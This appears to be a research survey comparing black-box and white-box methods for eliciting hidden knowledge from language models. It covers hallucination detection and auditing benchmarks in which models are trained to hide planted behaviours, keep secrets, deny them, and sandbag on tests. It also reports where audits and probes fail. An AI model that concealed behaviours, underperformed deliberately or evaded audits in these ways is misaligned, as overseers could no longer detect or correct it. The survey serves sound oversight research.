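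A fact that a probe finds but the output probabilities miss may still appear in the model's output in another context. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this with text outputs alone. They gave 13 models the beginning of a Wikipedia passage, cut off just before a fact, and asked them to supply it. They counted the fact as encoded if a model could usually do so. They then asked for the same fact in four ordinary questions. Two of these reversed the direction, for example by asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

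GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them reliably without reasoning. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may elicit some of the knowledge that appears hidden.

The models that failed to write an answer in 1,000 attempts also had to reply without reasoning first. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-32B about the same four kinds of facts. With reasoning on, the models found correct answers to some questions that they had missed in up to 100 samples without it. Part of the benefit came from extra computation. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 45.7% without reasoning to 55.4% when its reasoning was replaced with repetitions of "Let me think." Recalling related facts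 improved accuracy further.

The study makes the 9% figure harder to interpret as a limit on what outputs can reveal, since that figure applies to one prompt and to answers without reasoning. But the study doesn't show that reasoning recovers the particular answers a probe would have ranked first.

### Semantic entropy

Researchers have made a similar comparison for uncertainty. Models sometimes produce fluent but false answers, known as hallucinations. Token probabilities are an unreliable warning of these errors because they can be low even when the model strongly favors one answer, if the probability is split between phrasings of it such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra".

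Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about meaning instead. The researcher samples about ten answers and groups those that imply each other, as judged by another language model. If p(C) is the share of answers in group C, then

H = −Σ p(C) · log p(C)

Suppose five of the ten answers mean Canberra, four mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The semantic entropy is 0.94 with natural logarithms. If all ten mean the same city, the entropy is zero. This version needs only the text of the answers, so it works on models that don't return probabilities.

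A model that repeats the same mistake every time also has zero semantic entropy, so the method can't detect confident errors. It can also flag correct answers as errors. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) points out that some questions have several adequate answers with different meanings. For example, ten different replies to "Name a city in France" could all be correct.

Sampling accounts for most of the method's extra computation. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) reported a five- to tenfold increase over an ordinary answer. They therefore trained linear probes to predict from the activations of a single answer whether its semantic entropy would be high. Training the probes still requires sampling, but not labels for correct answers. The probes worked even on activations from before the model began to answer.

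*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods with probes trained directly on correctness. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers from four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Extra cost per question | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer | almost none | 0.646 | 0.662 | 0.622 |
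| Semantic entropy | ten more answers, then grouping | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 |
| Semantic entropy probe | almost none | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.610 |
| Correctness probe | almost none | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 |

Here a black-box method was the most accurate on average, though it took far more computation. The probes did better than the other method that needed little computation in all but one comparison. Each model's test set had only about 150 questions, so small differences could be due to chance.

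The averages hide large differences between models. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than the correctness probe for Llama-3.2-3B (0.884 versus 0.813) but a lower one for Qwen3-4B (0.844 versus 0.888). Many of Qwen's answers, including wrong ones, had a semantic entropy of zero, and the probe could still tell some of the wrong ones from the right ones. Combining the two methods raised Qwen's AUROC to 0.910. Averaged over the four models, however, the combination beat semantic entropy alone only on TriviaQA and did slightly worse on the two medical datasets.

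### Do the probes work on new data?

Semantic entropy needs no training on the task, whereas a probe may depend on patterns specific to its training questions. Kossen and colleagues trained probes on three datasets and tested them on a fourth. Probes trained to predict semantic entropy beat those trained to predict correctness by an average of 2 to 11 AUROC points, depending on the model, but neither matched semantic entropy itself. They attribute the gap between the probes to uncertainty being a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the outside world. But the models they tested, which included Llama 2, are now old, and Phillips and colleagues didn't test transfer.

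*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a less favourable result for probes trained on entropy than earlier work did. They failed to separate correct from incorrect answers, while probes trained on correctness succeeded. The paper attributes the failure to confident errors, which are especially common on TruthfulQA.

Correctness probes also have trouble transferring between datasets. Bhandari and colleagues trained an ordinary correctness probe for Gemma-2-2B on TriviaQA, where it reached an AUROC of 0.77. Its AUROC fell to 0.65 on HaluEval and 0.54 on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. The version with "True" or "False" after the answer scored 0.76 on TriviaQA, 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.65 on PopQA. It transferred better than the ordinary probe in five of six tests across three small models.

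Much higher figures usually come from training and testing on the same dataset. For example, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.997 for probes on HaluEval's questions, where checking whether repeated samples agreed was no better than guessing. The probes that Bhandari and colleagues trained on TriviaQA reached only 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval. The models and test conditions differed, but a gap this large suggests that the near-perfect score depends partly on cues specific to the dataset.

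## Tests that set black-box and white-box methods side by side

When two methods disagree about an ordinary model, it is hard to tell which is right, because nobody knows for certain what the model is doing. Researchers therefore plant a rule or behaviour in a model, called a model organism, and give it to an investigator who doesn't know what they planted. The investigator may be a team of people or another language model. Some investigators can only question the model, while others also get a tool that reads its activations or computes gradients. If those with the tool identify the planted behaviour more often, the tool has helped.

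### When asking would have been enough

Suppose a model that gives car-buying advice has a hidden rule to recommend only cars from 2010 or earlier. An investigator uses a white-box tool, sees a high score for the year and works out the rule. If the model would have answered "because the year is 2010 or earlier" when asked for its reason, the investigator didn't need the tool, even though it seemed to succeed. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this problem the elicitation confounder.

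They also prove a limit on how much a tool can help. The investigator has to predict the model's yes-or-no answer Y to a new input X. D is the record of earlier inputs and answers, V is any explanation the model has given, and W is the tool's output. For the best possible predictor,

accuracy with D, V and W − accuracy with D and V ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term under the root is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. If the model has fully explained its rule, W adds nothing and no tool can improve the best prediction. Otherwise, even a little new information may allow a gain. An improvement of five percentage points requires at least 0.005 nats, while a fair coin flip contains 0.69 nats.

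The bound applies to ideal predictors. A real investigator can miss something the earlier answers implied, and then benefit from a tool that only repeats it. The investigator can also do worse with a tool if its output is distracting.

### Hidden rules in 720 small models

Pando consists of 720 fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B. Each makes yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or violating a safety policy. For each decision, the model receives ten facts, such as a car's year, price and horsepower, and applies a hidden rule, which is a decision tree that uses one to four of them. A third of the models learned to add the true reason to each answer, a third learned to add a false reason that cites only irrelevant facts, and the rest learned to give no reason.

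The investigator, GPT-5.1, saw a model's answers to ten randomly chosen inputs and, in most conditions, the output of one tool on the same inputs. It wrote down the rule it inferred, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 new inputs. The black-box alternative to the white-box tools was a prefill, in which the researchers started the model's reply with its own answer and the word "because", then let it write ten more tokens.

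The table gives the percentage of new decisions that the investigator predicted correctly. The 90% confidence intervals are about two points either way.

| Added to the ten answers | Model gives no reason | True reason | False reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Prefill | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
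| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Search through decision trees, without a language model | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the models gave true reasons, the prefill matched or beat every white-box tool. When the reasons were false or absent, gradients and relevance patching (a related method that traces relevance backwards through the network) added about 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help in any condition.

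The last row is a program that looks for decision trees consistent with the ten answers and has them vote on each new input. With false reasons, it did as well as relevance patching without access to the model's internals, although it had the advantage of searching only decision trees, the correct type of rule. This suggests that the ten answers contained useful information GPT-5.1 failed to extract, and that some of the benefit from gradients may have come from making up for that failure.

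Gradients helped more in identifying which facts mattered. Zhong and colleagues scored this with F1, which penalises both missing facts and irrelevant ones. For models that gave no reason, relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. With rules that used four facts, F1 rose from 34.0% to 56.7%, but accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. The investigator knew more about which facts mattered but still had to guess the cutoffs, such as the price at which the decision changed.

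To find out why the other tools failed, the researchers also measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores for the car models came from which fact was being scored, and how much came from whether the rule used that fact. With the logit lens, which fact was being scored explained 47% of the variation, and whether the rule used it added only 2%. Some facts got higher scores than others whether or not they affected the decision. With relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%.

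An AI agent then ran 78 experiments over about 25 hours to try to build a better investigator. It improved on relevance patching by only one or two points of accuracy and found no new source of information.

The most helpful white-box tools in this test need gradients, which someone with only output probabilities can't compute. The closest substitute is to change one fact at a time and measure how the probability of "yes" changes, as leave-one-out does. With ten facts, this takes 11 runs per input. This method could plausibly recover much of the same information, but Pando doesn't test it because its investigators couldn't choose their own inputs.

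### Hidden behaviours in a larger model

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested more realistic behaviours in a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained 56 versions of it, four for each of 14 behaviours, including flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing programs that contain the answers to their own tests. For each behaviour, two versions were trained on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. The researchers also trained every version not to admit to its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger form of this training.

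The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. After questioning a model, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each model and set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It could find some behaviours, such as flattery, without the model confessing because they appeared in normal replies.

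Besides prefilling, the investigator could use two more black-box tools:

- User sampling has the model write the user's next message.
- Text completion has the model continue plain text, with no chat format.

A model trained not to reveal something as an assistant may still reveal it in these settings. But the tools alone left the success rate at about 35%. The rate rose substantially only when a second language model wrote many varied inputs for the tool and returned all the results. It then reached 51.6% with prefilling, 53.2% with user sampling and 58.0% with text completion. Both versions had the same access, so the improvement came from using that access better.

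The white-box tools helped only on models trained in certain ways. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five white-box tools averaged a success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for ordinary chat. On models that had learned from conversations, the tools did almost the same as ordinary chat. On models with the stronger training, they did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse.

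Black-box tools with a helper did better than white-box tools even in the best case for white-box tools. Text completion reached 86.6% on the same document-trained models, probably because continuing plain text is similar to how those models learned the behaviour.

The black-box and white-box tools used different inputs, so these figures don't show that activations contain less information than text. For the black-box tools, a second model wrote varied inputs, and the investigator could steer it with hints. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles used activations from 50 generic questions, which may never have triggered a behaviour that appears only in a specific situation.

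### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

A tool can also produce good evidence that doesn't lead to a correct guess, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For the model that cheats on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output format of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never requested the kind of program that would have exposed the cheating.

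Investigators had the same problem with black-box evidence. They didn't try text completion in two thirds of the runs where they had it. Another tool summarised test conversations in which a model became more and more enthusiastic. This was the hidden behaviour, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

Some tools lowered the success rate. Honesty steering, which adds a vector to the activations to make replies more truthful, reduced it to 22.3%. The steered models often produced false confessions of faults, and the investigator followed up these leads.

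When used well, either family of methods could determine whether the investigator found a behaviour. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The investigator found this in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with either prefilling or text completion. None of the white-box tools helped to find another behaviour, which was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. User sampling with a helper revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

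A benchmark like this therefore measures a tool and the investigator using it together. The investigator here, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might use the same evidence better.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, tested whether methods could recover one specific fact from a model. They trained 20 models to play a guessing game in which each model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The table shows the share of models for which each method found the word at least once in ten attempts.

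| Method | Guesses per attempt | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill ("My secret word is…") before the game | 1 | 15% |
| The same prefill after three turns of the game | 1 | 70% |
| Another model reads the hints and guesses | 1 | 95% |
| Logit lens | 1 | 35% |
| Logit lens | 5 | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1 | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 5 | 55% |

Simply reading the hints worked best, which is a clear example of the elicitation confounder. The logit lens slightly outperformed the later prefill, but only when it got five guesses and the prefill got one.

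Later that year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, added two other kinds of secret. One model acted on knowledge of the user's gender but denied having it, and another followed an encoded instruction without revealing its content. When investigators asked for the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling succeeded more than 90% of the time on these two models. Both methods did much worse on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that exact word, though asking for it in another language helped.

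The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also improved the investigators' guesses about the gender and the instruction, but by less. A model can refuse to answer a question without retrieving the secret, so its activations during the refusal may not contain the secret. White-box tools did better on ordinary questions, where the model had to use what it knew.

An earlier draft of the study was more favourable to white-box tools. For that draft, the researchers trained the secret-word and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased activation patterns towards the secret and made white-box tools look unrealistically effective on the secret word.

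### Dishonesty that wasn't planted for a test

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied models that Chinese developers had trained to censor politically sensitive topics, rather than models with planted secrets. Qwen3 models, for example, often make false claims about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, so they must contain some of the relevant knowledge. The researchers asked 90 questions about censored topics and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts.

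Three methods increased truthfulness most reliably: text completion, putting 16 earlier questions with truthful answers in the prompt, and fine-tuning on general examples of honesty. The fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed 73% of the facts over ten answers, compared with 26% for the original. Of the three methods, only fine-tuning requires the weights. The other two also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. User sampling, which had worked very well on the planted secrets, made the answers less honest. Sparse autoencoders showed no clear benefit.

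The researchers also tried to detect false answers. The censored models were good at this, nearly matching an uncensored model, when asked to judge their own answers as if another model had written them. Linear probes did about as well on the 8B model and worse on Qwen3-32B, but needed far less computation.

These investigators knew which topics to ask about, and black-box methods can fail badly without that knowledge. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models that secretly favour a particular party. Black-box audits barely distinguished these models from normal ones when the auditor didn't know whom the model favoured, and knowing this improved detection only modestly. The result applies to the black-box tools tested and doesn't show that white-box tools would have done better.

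### Finding models that underperform on purpose

A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest organised by the UK AI Security Institute with FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test. A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models by reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and using probes.

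The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging. It gave one of the actual sandbaggers a 25% probability of sandbagging and concluded that this was the only model fit to deploy.

The false alarms had several causes. The red team had given two honest models strange but harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, and software that analysed the answers flagged these as suspicious. The third honest model was a copy of a small, trusted model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected it to perform better because it appeared larger, so they read its ordinary mistakes as deliberate. The team had also hoped that certain prompts would improve sandbaggers' scores more than those of honest models, but some honest models improved just as much.

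The probes did better than these black-box methods. They were trained to distinguish a model's activations when it played an honest character from its activations when it played a dishonest one. Across many tests, their scores were clearly higher for the sandbagger that the team missed.

But the probes also reacted to double negatives and to repeated multiple-choice options. They gave one honest model a high score, which disappeared when the researchers later compared it with a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations. They scored the other sandbagger no higher for deception when it was sandbagging than when it wasn't. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

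The evidence for probes therefore comes largely from one model. The rules also favoured probes, since the red team could train its models to evade black-box detection but not detectors that read activations. In an easier practice round, black-box methods had identified one of the two sandbagging models with no false positives.

False alarms would be a bigger problem outside the game, where sandbagging may be rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models sandbag, and a detector catches 90% of them but flags 10% of the honest ones. It would flag 9 sandbaggers and 99 honest models, so only about 8% of the flagged models would be sandbaggers.

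In a second phase, the blue team could also train the models. Training on one correct example of a task revealed the sandbagger the team had missed, and the team's score rose to two out of five. Later analysis showed that this training would have restored the other sandbagger's performance too. But the training also improved some honest models, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The contest had only five models and one blue team, which is too few to give reliable error rates for any method.

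### Why the results differ

The studies differ most clearly in how much a model's output revealed about it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained 163 models to give biased answers to medical questions depending on a patient's race, gender or age. A black-box investigator tended to be more successful when a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias more often (a correlation of 0.79). White-box tools helped with the racial bias, but honesty steering made the investigator slightly worse at finding the age bias.

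How researchers train a behaviour into a model also affects how well white-box methods work. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The success of activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens still varied greatly with the training method.

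The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers had mixed it into a stage of the model's original training, which is more realistic than adding it afterwards. It was generally much harder to find in models that had learned it from another model's answers. White-box results on ordinary model organisms may therefore overstate how well these methods find behaviours that develop during normal training.

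The training can also damage the models. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 of the car-buying models from Pando that had learned to give no reason. These models' scores on a test of chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and one produced no explanation when asked. Some of the results for models that give no reason may therefore reflect lost abilities rather than having learned to withhold reasons.

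They then retrained the models in a way that better preserved their general abilities. The logit lens improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that damage to the models' abilities may partly explain why the logit lens did so poorly in the original test.

The results also varied a lot by chance. Five runs of the same investigator, with the same tool and model, gave accuracies from 47% to 87%. Averaging over hundreds of models reduces this variation, but the result of auditing a single model could depend heavily on chance.

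Karvonen and colleagues found that tools that read activations gave no benefit in investigating behaviours that nobody had planted, whichever of three model families they used as the investigator. Barez and colleagues cite this study in their survey when they conclude that current white-box tools don't clearly help automated investigators, so their conclusion isn't independent evidence.

Internal access is likely to help most when queries are scarce. When the investigator saw only three answers from a Pando model that gave false reasons or none, relevance patching improved accuracy by about 10 points. This advantage shrank as the investigator saw more answers. In AuditBench, the investigator could ask many questions and choose them itself, which favours black-box methods.

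The effect of model size is harder to judge because the studies also differed in almost everything else. The models ranged from about one billion parameters in the tests of harmless quirks to several hundred billion in the study of censorship, which tried only black-box methods on its largest models. Larger models may be better at reporting on themselves. When Casademunt and colleagues asked models directly whether their last answer had been inaccurate, Qwen3-32B did fairly well, while the 8B model said its answer had been inaccurate more often after true answers than after false ones. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two models differ in more than size.

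### Generated text instead of probabilities

Most of the black-box tools in these tests used only generated text, so the results provide little evidence about what an investigator could do with the full output distribution. Cywiński and colleagues define black-box methods as those that supply tokens to a model and sample the tokens that follow. They count user sampling as black-box, although standard interfaces don't offer it.

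In Pando, for example, the investigator saw "yes" or "no" but not the probability of "yes". Suppose a model rejects cars above $50,000. It might give "yes" a probability of 0.99 for a car at $20,000 and 0.6 for one at $49,000. An investigator could learn much more about the cutoff from those two probabilities than from two identical "yes" answers. Trouble finding cutoffs limited the investigators' performance on the harder rules.

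The secret-word tests have a similar limitation. The prefill showed the investigator only the model's single most likely completion, so the investigator would have missed a secret word that ranked second. The logit lens showed several likely tokens from a middle layer. The methods therefore differed both in which layer the prediction came from and in how much of it the investigator could see. A fairer test would also give the black-box investigator the most likely tokens from the model's final output.
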